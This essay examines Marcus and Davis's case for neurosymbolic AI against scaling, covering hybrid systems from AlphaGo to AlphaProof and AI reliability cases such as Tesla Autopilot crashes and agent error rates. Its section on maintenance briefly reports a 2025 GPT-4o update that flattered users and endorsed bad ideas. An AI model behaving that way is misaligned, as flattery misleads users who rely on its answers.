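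| 6 | Mr. Thompson counts M twice | None of M is missing | W is Mr. Thompson's |

The program also needs background knowledge. Two of the facts that Marcus and Davis list can serve as rules:

1. If person x believes p, p is important to x, and x learns that p may be false, then x urgently tries to check p.
2. A person can check whether an object is in a pocket by feeling the outside of the pocket.

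Now the program can explain the slap. It binds x to Mr. Thompson and p to "W is in P". He believes p at time 2, and p is important to him because W contains his money and people care about their money. At time 3 he learns from Almanzo's question that p may be false. All the conditions of the first rule are now true, so Mr. Thompson will urgently try to check p. He can do this by feeling P, according to the second rule, and he does so at time 4. The same two rules, with other bindings, would explain why a traveller pats her coat when somebody mentions passports.

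The model can also answer the question that Marcus and Davis thought was beyond deep learning, about what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge where he expected his wallet. The program keeps times 1 to 3 and changes the event at time 4. It needs one more rule, that people who check a belief and find what they expected keep believing it. Mr. Thompson then believes that W is in P, so he tells Almanzo that he has not lost a wallet, and the events at times 5 and 6 do not happen. But Almanzo still has W, so Mr. Thompson will be mistaken until he reaches into his pocket. The program can work this out only because it records where the wallet is separately from where Mr. Thompson thinks it is.

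This looks easy because a person has already read the story, picked out the six events that matter and chosen the right rules. A real system would have to find them among millions of other true statements about people, pockets and streets. It would also have to handle exceptions, since a man with a tray of glasses in his hands would not slap his pocket.

### The neural part

Marcus and Davis did not want to go back to coding everything by hand. In *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, they concede that classical AI is "mediocre at best at learning". Marcus wrote that Cyc had taken thousands of person-years of work and called the results so far uncompelling. He also wrote that variables and rules can express what a system knows but don't explain how it could learn anything.

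The neural part would handle learning and perception. Marcus gave the example of someone who has never seen a zebra but has read that zebras are like horses with stripes. In a hybrid system, a network could learn from photographs what horses and stripes look like, and the symbolic part could combine the two according to the definition. The system could then recognize its first zebra. Marcus said he knew of no system that could use a dictionary definition so precisely. He also wasn't committed to deep learning for the learning part, and thought something needing less data or energy might replace it.

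### The programme of 2020

*The Next Decade in AI* turns the book's proposal into a four-part research programme: hybrid architecture, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models. Marcus wanted what he called robust AI, which would apply its knowledge as reliably and flexibly as an ordinary adult but would not have to be superhuman.

Marcus could already point to working hybrids. Google Search combined neural networks with the Knowledge Graph, a large symbolic database of facts. AlphaGo used networks to judge positions and a search tree to explore possible moves, and it played worse with the networks alone. OpenAI had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, but the neural network only controlled the hand's movements, while a conventional program called Kociemba's algorithm worked out which faces to turn. Marcus noted that OpenAI's paper used the word "neural" 13 times but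 never used the word "hybrid".

These systems show that engineers can combine the two approaches, but people had given the Go and Rubik's cube systems an exact description of the problem. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues published in 2019, came closer to what Marcus wanted. It answered questions about pictures by translating each question into a short program, such as one that finds the red objects and counts them. It learned what "red" looks like from pictures paired with questions and answers, but its designers supplied the operations, such as filtering and counting. Its main test used computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. Marcus said it integrated the two approaches "at least in principle, if not yet at scale".

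Marcus's main example for the second part of the programme, large-scale knowledge, was a tea kettle. With the lid on, water can come out only through the spout. In one of GPT-2's continuations, it came out of the top half of the kettle and could also flow out of the bottom half. In 2017 Marcus, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had written logical axioms about containers, none of which mentions kettles. One says that two objects cannot occupy the same space, and another that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. Marcus thought that a robot with such axioms might work out how to use a kettle of an unfamiliar shape, even one with a hidden spout, if it could also connect the axioms with what it saw.

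The system would use this knowledge to reason. Suppose that at noon a child is alone with a closed jar containing a cookie, and that at 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. We can infer that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. The child must have taken out the cookie before eating it and before closing the jar, but we can't tell whether the child ate the cookie or closed the jar first. A program can represent this by recording the order of the events where it is known and leaving the order of those two unspecified. Marcus thought that Cyc showed what such reasoning could achieve, because it could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and expected. But engineers had first translated the plot into logic by hand.

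### What the proposal leaves out

That translation is the largest gap in the proposal. For the fourth part of the programme, a system would have to build its own cognitive models from text or video, and Marcus admitted that this process was "in no way yet automated". A text often supports more than one plausible model, and choosing between them takes knowledge and reasoning. He guessed that nobody could automate the process properly without the other three parts. This makes the programme hard to carry out, because a system needs a lot of knowledge to build good models and needs those models to learn from what it reads.

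Other parts are also vague. Marcus wrote that the built-in frameworks might take the form of logic or something "perhaps not yet invented". He knew of no system that could learn axioms like the ones about containers. No one knew either how to find the few relevant facts in a huge store quickly enough to use them. He said that calling the right architecture a hybrid is like saying a web browser should be written in a general-purpose programming language, which is true but doesn't tell anyone how to write one.

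The recipe near the end of *Rebooting AI* has the same weakness. Marcus and Davis list the frameworks, the reasoning and the connections to perception and language, then add a "keystone", a system that learns as a child does from everything it reads, sees and hears. They describe what this system would achieve but not how it would work, although symbolic AI had never been good at learning.

Marcus's paper also makes it hard to say what would refute the proposal. He acknowledged that engineers might build symbolic operations into a neural network without realizing it. He would count a successful network as a victory for both neural networks and symbols if it turned out to contain parts that worked as variables and bindings, and as a defeat for symbols if it contained nothing of the kind. The success of a large neural network therefore can't settle the question until researchers can see how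 the network works, which the tracing methods of 2025 only partly allowed.

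## Has AI progressed through hybrids or through larger neural networks?

In March 2019, six months before *Rebooting AI* came out, Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay against the kind of system that Marcus and Davis wanted. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, had helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He wrote that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective "by a large margin" (Sutton, 2019).

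Sutton's explanation was the falling price of computing. On a fixed computer, the easiest way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, computers become much more powerful, and the programs that can use the extra power overtake the others. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing power.

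Sutton also thought that the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He told researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, and to build in only methods that can discover such things. His advice was directly opposed to that of Marcus and Davis, who wanted machines to start with frameworks for time, space and causality.

Marcus replied in *The Next Decade in AI* that Sutton's successes all came from closed-ended tasks. A program can't practice millions of times on an open-ended problem like the one Apollo 13's engineers faced, when they had to repair a damaged spacecraft's air supply before the astronauts suffocated. Marcus also answered people who rejected symbols as biologically implausible. He wrote that nobody knows how a brain plays chess at Kasparov's level either, and that engineers can use machinery brains lack, such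 as arithmetic circuits on a chip. His reply to Sutton is weakest on conversation and general reasoning. He classed them as open-ended and expected raw computing power to give only spotty results there, but language models have since improved most in those areas.

### Montreal, December 2019

Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio for two hours in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Bengio agreed with much of Marcus's diagnosis. He had recently written that machine learning generalized poorly outside the training distribution, and at a conference that month he proposed System 2 deep learning, named after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. JPT describes this as a new generation of neural networks that would be able to handle compositionality, causal structure and unfamiliar kinds of data.

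Marcus and Bengio differed on how to get there. After the debate, in a passage that Marcus quotes, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "the form of symbolic-like computation which humans may actually perform" without the machinery of classical AI. He expected such networks to share people's limits, such as coping with only a few levels of nesting, but also to learn, handle uncertainty, and avoid a serious inefficiency of classical reasoning, which has to search through a huge number of possible chains of inference. Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them.

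Bengio and Marcus could both be right, since a network that learned to bind variables from data would be consistent with either position. That may be why accounts of their debate vary. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports common ground on hybrid systems and differences over terminology, while Marcus later wrote in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". According to the organizer's page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the two exchanged five more pieces in the nine days after the debate, and several of the titles are about what "deep learning" means.

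The definitions matter because either side can broaden its own. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being neurologically based, which would exclude very little. But Marcus's list of promising hybrids is similarly broad. It includes the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, whose perception component learns by adjusting weights, and a transformer with added machinery for representing variables. Many researchers would have called both deep learning. If they count as hybrids, then much of the field was already doing what Marcus recommended, and he disagreed only with people who rejected symbols outright.

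Geoffrey Hinton rejected hybrid systems. In 2015 he compared symbols in AI to the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once wrongly thought light needed to travel through. He later told European officials that investing in hybrids would be a huge mistake, comparing it to sticking with petrol engines in the age of electric cars.

### Larger models and the wall

Marcus and Davis forecast in 2019 that more data and more layers would not be enough. The next few years tested this directly, because OpenAI kept the basic design of GPT-2 and made it much larger. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for the effect of size. For a network with N parameters (mostly weights) and plenty of training text, the average loss in predicting the next token was roughly

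L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, the typical probability assigned to the right token doubles, from about 10 to 20 per cent. Because the exponent is small, a network ten times larger cuts the loss by only 16 per cent.

Although predicting words and reasoning are different abilities, language models improved at both together. GPT-2 answered "seventeen" to the sum about frogs on a log. GPT-3 got the sum right in 2020 but wrong in 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023.

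Marcus restated the forecast in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for Nautilus. He pointed out that Kaplan's formula concerned word prediction, not comprehension, and was an observed trend that might not last. DeepMind's tests of models larger than GPT-3 had shown that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought the field might already be near diminishing returns.

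Marcus also cited a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time. The best purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that winning required abstract knowledge of the things in the game, because nobody can memorize a map that changes. That is plausible, but the winning program also depended on strategies that people had written into it. Sutton would expect such a program to lead for a while, so one contest can't show which approach will do better in the long run.

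A month after the essay came out, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a picture he had made with the prompt "deep learning hitting a wall". ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 the next March, with large gains in reasoning and common sense, two of the areas where Marcus had said that scaling was faltering.

Marcus was closer to right about truthfulness and toxicity, which size alone did not fix. OpenAI made more progress by training GPT-3 further on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this extra training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Marcus mentioned this work in his essay only to mock a false answer about the benefits of eating socks. The work suggests that he was right about the limits of size but wrong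 about the remedy, because the extra training changed the network's weights and added no symbolic machinery.

By late 2024, the original method of training larger networks on more text was producing smaller gains. The investor Marc Andreessen said that several companies' models were reaching the same ceiling. Marcus conceded in *How to Rethink A.I.* (2025), published in The New York Times, that "scaling worked for a while", but wrote that xAI's Grok 4 was only moderately better than Grok 2 despite a hundred times as much training.

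By then, companies had found another use for computing power. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its first reasoning model, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent without a calculator or any other tool. One method of improving neural networks had reached a real limit, but companies got past it mostly by training the networks further in other ways.

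### What the symbolic parts contribute

Marcus counts several of the best-known AI successes since 2016 as hybrids. The table shows how each divides the work between neural and symbolic parts. It also includes the 2025 Olympiad models, which are the clearest evidence against his view.

| System | Neural part | Symbolic part | What the symbolic part contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Suggests moves and judges positions | A search tree that follows the rules of Go | Looks ahead to the consequences of each move |
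| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Suggests points and lines to add to a diagram | An engine that applies rules of geometry | Derives new facts with certainty |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Suggests steps in a formal proof | Lean, a program that checks proofs | Rejects every invalid step |
| Olympiad models (2025) | Write proofs in ordinary language | None during the contest, as far as the companies disclosed | Nothing during the contest |
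| Chatbot with a code interpreter | Decides when code would help and writes it | A Python interpreter | Carries out the calculation exactly |
| Claude Code | Plans changes to software and writes them | Tools that edit files, run commands and run tests | Carries out the commands and reports errors |

AlphaGo's search tree records possible continuations of the game. To choose which move to explore next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

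Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network first assigned to the move, n is how often the program has explored the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. The program has tried a favoured move 80 times, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.52, which gives a total of about 0.58. It has tried an unusual move only 4 times, with P = 0.1 and Q = 0.50, which gives 0.70. The program therefore explores the unusual move next. As n grows, the bonus for novelty shrinks, and Q falls if the results are poor.

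DeepMind measured how much this search added in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without any human games. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss, the network alone rated 3,055 and the network with search rated 5,185. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Marcus is right that search is indispensable to play at that level. But search is also one of the two general methods that Sutton recommended, and the program became stronger when DeepMind stopped training it on human games. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports both Marcus's view of architecture and Sutton's view of human knowledge.

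Combining a neural network with tree search did not make Go programs robust either. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, which uses both, in more than 97 per cent of games by causing it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. A strong amateur then learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15.

AlphaGeometry is a better example of the hybrid that Marcus had in mind, because its symbolic engine and its language model each do something that the other did badly at the time. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. The result then follows from the rules of geometry, but those rules don't indicate that the extra point would be useful. In AlphaGeometry, the symbolic engine derives everything it can from the diagram. If that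 isn't enough, the language model suggests an addition and the engine tries again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, and with the language model it solved 25. GPT-4 alone solved none.

AlphaProof covers other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program can check every step. During training, a network suggested steps, Lean accepted or rejected them, and the network learned from the proofs that passed. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total.

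A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each entered a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. Each model solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. OpenAI said that its model used no tools. This is the strongest evidence against the view that reliable reasoning needs separate symbolic machinery, because the kind of task that called for Lean in 2024 no longer did in 2025. However, neither company published its full training method, and a program such as Lean may have marked some of the practice answers. People also had to read the proofs to check them.

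Lean is still valuable because it can check a proof without anyone having to trust the language model's reasoning. In January 2026, users of GPT-5.2 obtained an argument for an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a system called Aristotle turned it into a proof that Lean accepted. Somebody still had to check that the formal statement matched the question.

### The dispute over who was vindicated

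In 2025 Marcus began to claim victory. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to a Python interpreter in 2023, so that the model could write a program, run it and use the output. Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) called this "putting programs inside", which Hinton had derided. It also cited François Chollet's view that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. Marcus's main evidence was a graph of Grok 4's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Scores levelled off as training grew, then rose sharply when the model could use tools, from about 25 to 39 per cent by xAI's figures. The tools included web search as well as Python, so only part of this gain came from running code.

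Marcus expanded his claim in 2026, when a leak exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* pointed to a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points and called it classical symbolic AI. He wrote that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that this was a "massive vindication for me personally". In a post on X, he added that Claude Code combined 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code with a leading language model.

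The line counts prove little. Every large program has branches, including many that handle windows, passwords and error messages, and Marcus himself called the symbolic code "a mess". To show that this code explains Claude Code's success, he would need results from running a weaker model inside it, or the same model without most of it.

Sceptics also objected that Marcus had lowered his standard. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of the 2025 essay, a commenter called ACCount36 wrote that if a Python interpreter counts as a win for Marcus, the big companies have been "winning" since 2022. The design in the book required much more than an interpreter. Its symbolic machinery would hold knowledge of wallets, pockets and people's beliefs, and would reason over a cognitive model of the situation. A Python interpreter contains none of this. When a chatbot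 answers a question about a lost wallet, the neural network interprets the question, supplies the common sense and determines whether a program would help.

Marcus's defenders can point out that his 2018 paper already described deep learning as one tool among many and called for combining it with symbolic systems. But in 2020 he also wrote that the transformer's lack of cognitive models was "bleak news" for anyone who hoped to use a transformer as input to a reasoning system. AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and the chatbots that write Python all use transformers in more or less this way. The hybrids that succeeded are therefore a kind he had considered unpromising, at least with the transformers of the time. By his own account, only the first part of his 2020 programme, hybrid architecture, has been realised, while the large-scale knowledge, reasoning and cognitive models are still to come.

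Some of Marcus's opponents were also wrong if they claimed that a network trained only to predict text would do everything once it was large enough. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, are right to reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have defended a narrower view. According to Data Science Central, they think that a model is not a hybrid if it learns to manipulate symbols for itself. On that definition, a chatbot that has learned to write Python is still a neural network using a tool. Sutton has not changed his view. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

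### Telling the two readings apart

One way to settle this is to keep the symbolic part fixed and change the network. SWE-bench tests how well models repair faults in real software, and its makers run many models inside the same program of about 100 lines, which does little more than pass commands to the computer. GPT-4o repaired about 22 per cent of the faults, and Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, repaired about 74 per cent. The later scores are somewhat inflated because leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as OpenAI found in 2026. Even so, a gain this large with the same 100 lines is hard to attribute to symbolic code, and it counts against Marcus's explanation of Claude Code.

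Research mathematics gives a similar result. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and those in its top tier can take specialists weeks to solve. When the research group Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Within a year the best scores were several times higher. Epoch had let models run Python from the start, so gaining access to it cannot explain the rise.

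The opposite test keeps the network and changes what surrounds it. OpenAI took 64 answers from o1 to each AIME problem and kept the most common one, which raised o1's score from 74 to 83 per cent. Marcus counts this kind of repetition and voting as borrowed from symbolic AI, but the gain is much smaller than the one that came from training o1. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness is larger and supports him better. But neither change added a theory of space or causality, which the book had recommended.

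Donald Knuth's experience shows how closely a language model and conventional programs can work together. Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had spent several weeks on a problem about splitting a certain kind of network into three closed loops that each visit every point. In March 2026 he wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude had come up with ideas and tested them by writing a series of small programs, which a computer ran. It might never have found the pattern without those programs. Knuth then proved that the pattern always works when the size of the network is odd.

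Successive versions of the same system also show which parts engineers keep. In 2022 Marcus praised AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a hybrid with carefully constructed representations of three-dimensional structure. In 2024 DeepMind replaced many of those specialized components in AlphaFold 3 with a more general network that works directly on the positions of atoms, and the new version handled a wider range of molecules with better accuracy. The Olympiad systems changed in a similar way when they switched from Lean to English. As networks improved, engineers tended to remove specialized knowledge of a subject, much as Sutton predicted. They have kept search, code interpreters and proof checkers, which are now more common than in 2019.

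Hybrids closer to the book's design still do well on some structured tasks. In early 2026 Matthias Scheutz and colleagues at Tufts University tested simulated robots on the Tower of Hanoi, using blocks. A system with a symbolic planner and neural control of the movements succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while a large neural model that produced movements directly from pictures and instructions succeeded 34 per cent of the time. With an extra block that was not in the training examples, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural model failed every time. But a planner can represent the Tower of Hanoi completely because the puzzle has only a few exact rules, which is not true of tasks in a kitchen.

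## What would make an AI system trustworthy?

Marcus and Davis thought a machine with common sense would be more reliable than one that used statistics alone, and that it could follow a rule against harming people because it would know what harm is. But they didn't think common sense would be enough. In "Trust", the last chapter of *Rebooting AI*, they urge AI developers to copy the habits of engineers who build lifts, cars and aircraft, and want laws and industry standards to make those habits compulsory. The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust* contains part of the chapter and an interview in which Marcus discusses testing and regulation.

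### Cars, faces, job applicants and cancer patients

Marcus and Davis complained that Teslas on Autopilot "keep rear-ending parked emergency vehicles" (quoted by Turck). Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. On 22 January 2018 a Tesla was following another car on a motorway in Culver City, California, when the car ahead changed lanes to avoid a fire truck standing across the lane with its lights flashing. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 miles an hour. In *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and to a design that let the driver stop paying attention.

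There were many more such crashes. The American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began an investigation in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of them the front of a Tesla on Autopilot struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes, and in 59 of these it was at least five seconds. Tesla recalled about two million cars.

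The defect NHTSA identified was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive and had a name that invited them to trust it too much, not that it failed to recognize fire trucks. This fits Marcus and Davis's gullibility gap better than their argument about missing common sense. In an interview, Violante's *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, Marcus gave cars on autopilot as an example of the gap. The count of crashes can't show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because Tesla does not learn of every crash.

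Some drivers remained inattentive after the recall. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver told police that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, switched on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

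The face recognition example comes from a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in July 2018. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Marcus and Davis reported these numbers correctly but left out a dispute about the settings. The ACLU used the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, while Amazon said that police should use 99 per cent. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a face recognition match, often without checking basic evidence such as an alibi.

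*Bibliography for Rebooting AI* lists news reports from 2018 as sources on the hiring program and Watson. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had trained a program on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers removed the effect of that word but could not be sure that the program wouldn't discriminate in some other way, and the company gave up the project. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates, so the case shows a risk more than a known harm to applicants. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older applicants to bring a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for thousands of employers. Workday denies discriminating.

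IBM sold a version of Watson, its *Jeopardy!* winner, to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, a man was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital that helped to train Watson said it believed this was part of a test, not advice about a real patient. The engineer Missy Cummings (2021) included Watson's medical work among AI's "spectacular failures" in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, and Marcus later devoted a podcast episode to it, Aventine's *How IBM’s Big Bet Failed*. IBM agreed to sell most of the business in 2022. But Watson is weak evidence against deep learning in particular. According to STAT, doctors had trained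 it on a small number of invented patients, which would have been a poor basis for any program.

### Margins and backups

Good engineers leave a safety margin. Marcus and Davis give the example of a lift that engineers build to carry five tons, although nobody expects it to carry more than half a ton. They write in The Economist that if a driverless car's pedestrian detector seems good enough at 99.9999 per cent accuracy, its makers should aim for 99.99999 per cent.

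The extra decimal place matters because a fleet of cars makes so many detections. Over a billion of them, the expected number of errors is

10⁹ × (1 − 0.999999) = 1,000 at 99.9999 per cent
10⁹ × (1 − 0.9999999) = 100 at 99.99999 per cent

An error by a self-driving car does not always cause an accident. Its camera takes many pictures each second, so a car that misses a pedestrian in one picture may detect her in the next. But if an unusual pose or a dark coat causes the error, the car may miss her in all of them. The ACLU's face recognition test shows that high accuracy can give little protection. The test compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, or about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members matched one photograph, the software was right in 99.9998 per cent of comparisons and still linked one member in 19 to somebody else's arrest.

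Engineers also add backups. A bicycle has two brakes, and the space shuttle had five identical computers, any one of which could keep it flying. If a part and its backup fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual probabilities, so two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand would both miss only one in a million. But if fog blinds both sensors, the backup helps very little. Similarly, four of the shuttle's computers ran the same program, and one programming mistake could have disabled them all, so the designers had a separate team write the program for the fifth.

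Marcus and Davis thought driverless cars should have lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as cameras. They found Elon Musk's decision to do without lidar "both risky and surprising". NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is now examining a closely related weakness in Tesla's cars. In March 2026 it stepped up an inquiry into nine crashes in which Full Self-Driving had failed to warn drivers promptly when fog, glare or dust affected the cameras, according to the Associated Press article *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). NHTSA records that one of the nine crashes was fatal. Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of them. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million cars, and in July NHTSA was still asking Tesla for data.

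Waymo's taxis use cameras, lidar and radar. Its researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This result supports Marcus and Davis's engineering advice, though Waymo also maps its streets in detail and limits where its cars go, so lidar can't be the only reason for the low crash rate. The result also counts against their view that systems built on deep learning could not be trusted with driving until machines understood the world more deeply.

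### When something goes wrong

Even a system with backups needs a fail-safe, a last-ditch way of preventing disaster. A driverless car can usually stop as a last resort, but that may not work when hundreds of cars do it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked them. Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had come in at once.

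Marcus and Davis also wanted AI systems to be easy to maintain, because every product needs repairs and updates. But updates can introduce new faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Its automated tests and trials with users had looked good but had not measured this fault, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and went back to an older version, which Marcus and Davis would have advised keeping available.

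For critical uses, Marcus and Davis preferred older methods with a long record. They wrote that the power grid was no place to try out "some hotshot graduate student's latest algorithm". They also complained that AI systems seldom went through stress tests like the crash tests and climate tests for cars. Makers of the largest language models now routinely pay people to attack a model before its release, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models too. These tests can uncover faults, but passing them doesn't establish how reliable a model is.

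### Why testing falls short of a guarantee

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2019 that nobody could say how to guarantee that a machine-learning system would work within a given tolerance. They imagined a carmaker claiming that its engine worked 95 per cent of the time without saying at what temperatures. Marcus told The Economist that developers mostly tried a system in a range of circumstances and, if it worked, hoped for the best.

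Part of the difficulty is the number of tests. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each test, independently, and that it passes n tests without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

n ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pedestrian detector makes no more than one error in ten million, its makers would need about 30 million tests without an error. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for whole cars in 2016. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe.

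Even a large test measures reliability only in conditions like those it includes, and the accidents that worry Marcus and Davis happen in conditions nobody thought to include. For some conventional software, such as flight controls, engineers can instead prove mathematically that the program meets its specification. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, but those networks had only a handful of inputs, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so engineers cannot prove that a system will always recognize one.

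If developers can't make a system perfect, they would at least like to know why it fails so that they can fix it. Marcus therefore called explainable AI "a bandage". He thought explanations might be the best that developers could do for now, although a program can give a clear reason for a wrong answer. He objected to current AI mainly because it was not trustworthy enough, and only secondarily because it could not explain itself.

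A medical trial offers some support for putting validation first. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists using an AI system. The main result, published in The Lancet in January 2026, was that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per thousand women, compared with 1.76). The researchers could establish this without explaining how the network worked. Marcus had asked for the kind of caution with driverless cars that regulators apply to new drugs, and this trial came close to that standard. However, it tested one system for one task, and a chatbot has no definite list of tasks to test.

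### Errors over a long task

Since 2019 companies have begun to sell AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on a user's behalf. Small error rates matter more here because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds with probability r and errors are independent, a task of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. A task of 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time.

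| Reliability of each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are seldom independent, and an agent that notices a mistake can often correct it, so the table is too pessimistic for many tasks. A program can also reduce errors by taking three independent answers at each step and going with the majority. The error rate per step then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 97 per cent. The million-step solution to the Tower of Hanoi relied on this kind of voting. Voting works less well when the answers contain the same mistake, or when there is no simple way to tell whether two answers agree.

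METR, a research organization in California, measures how well AI agents complete longer tasks, mostly in software. It records how long skilled people take over each task, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. In November 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes, so users who wanted the higher reliability had to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

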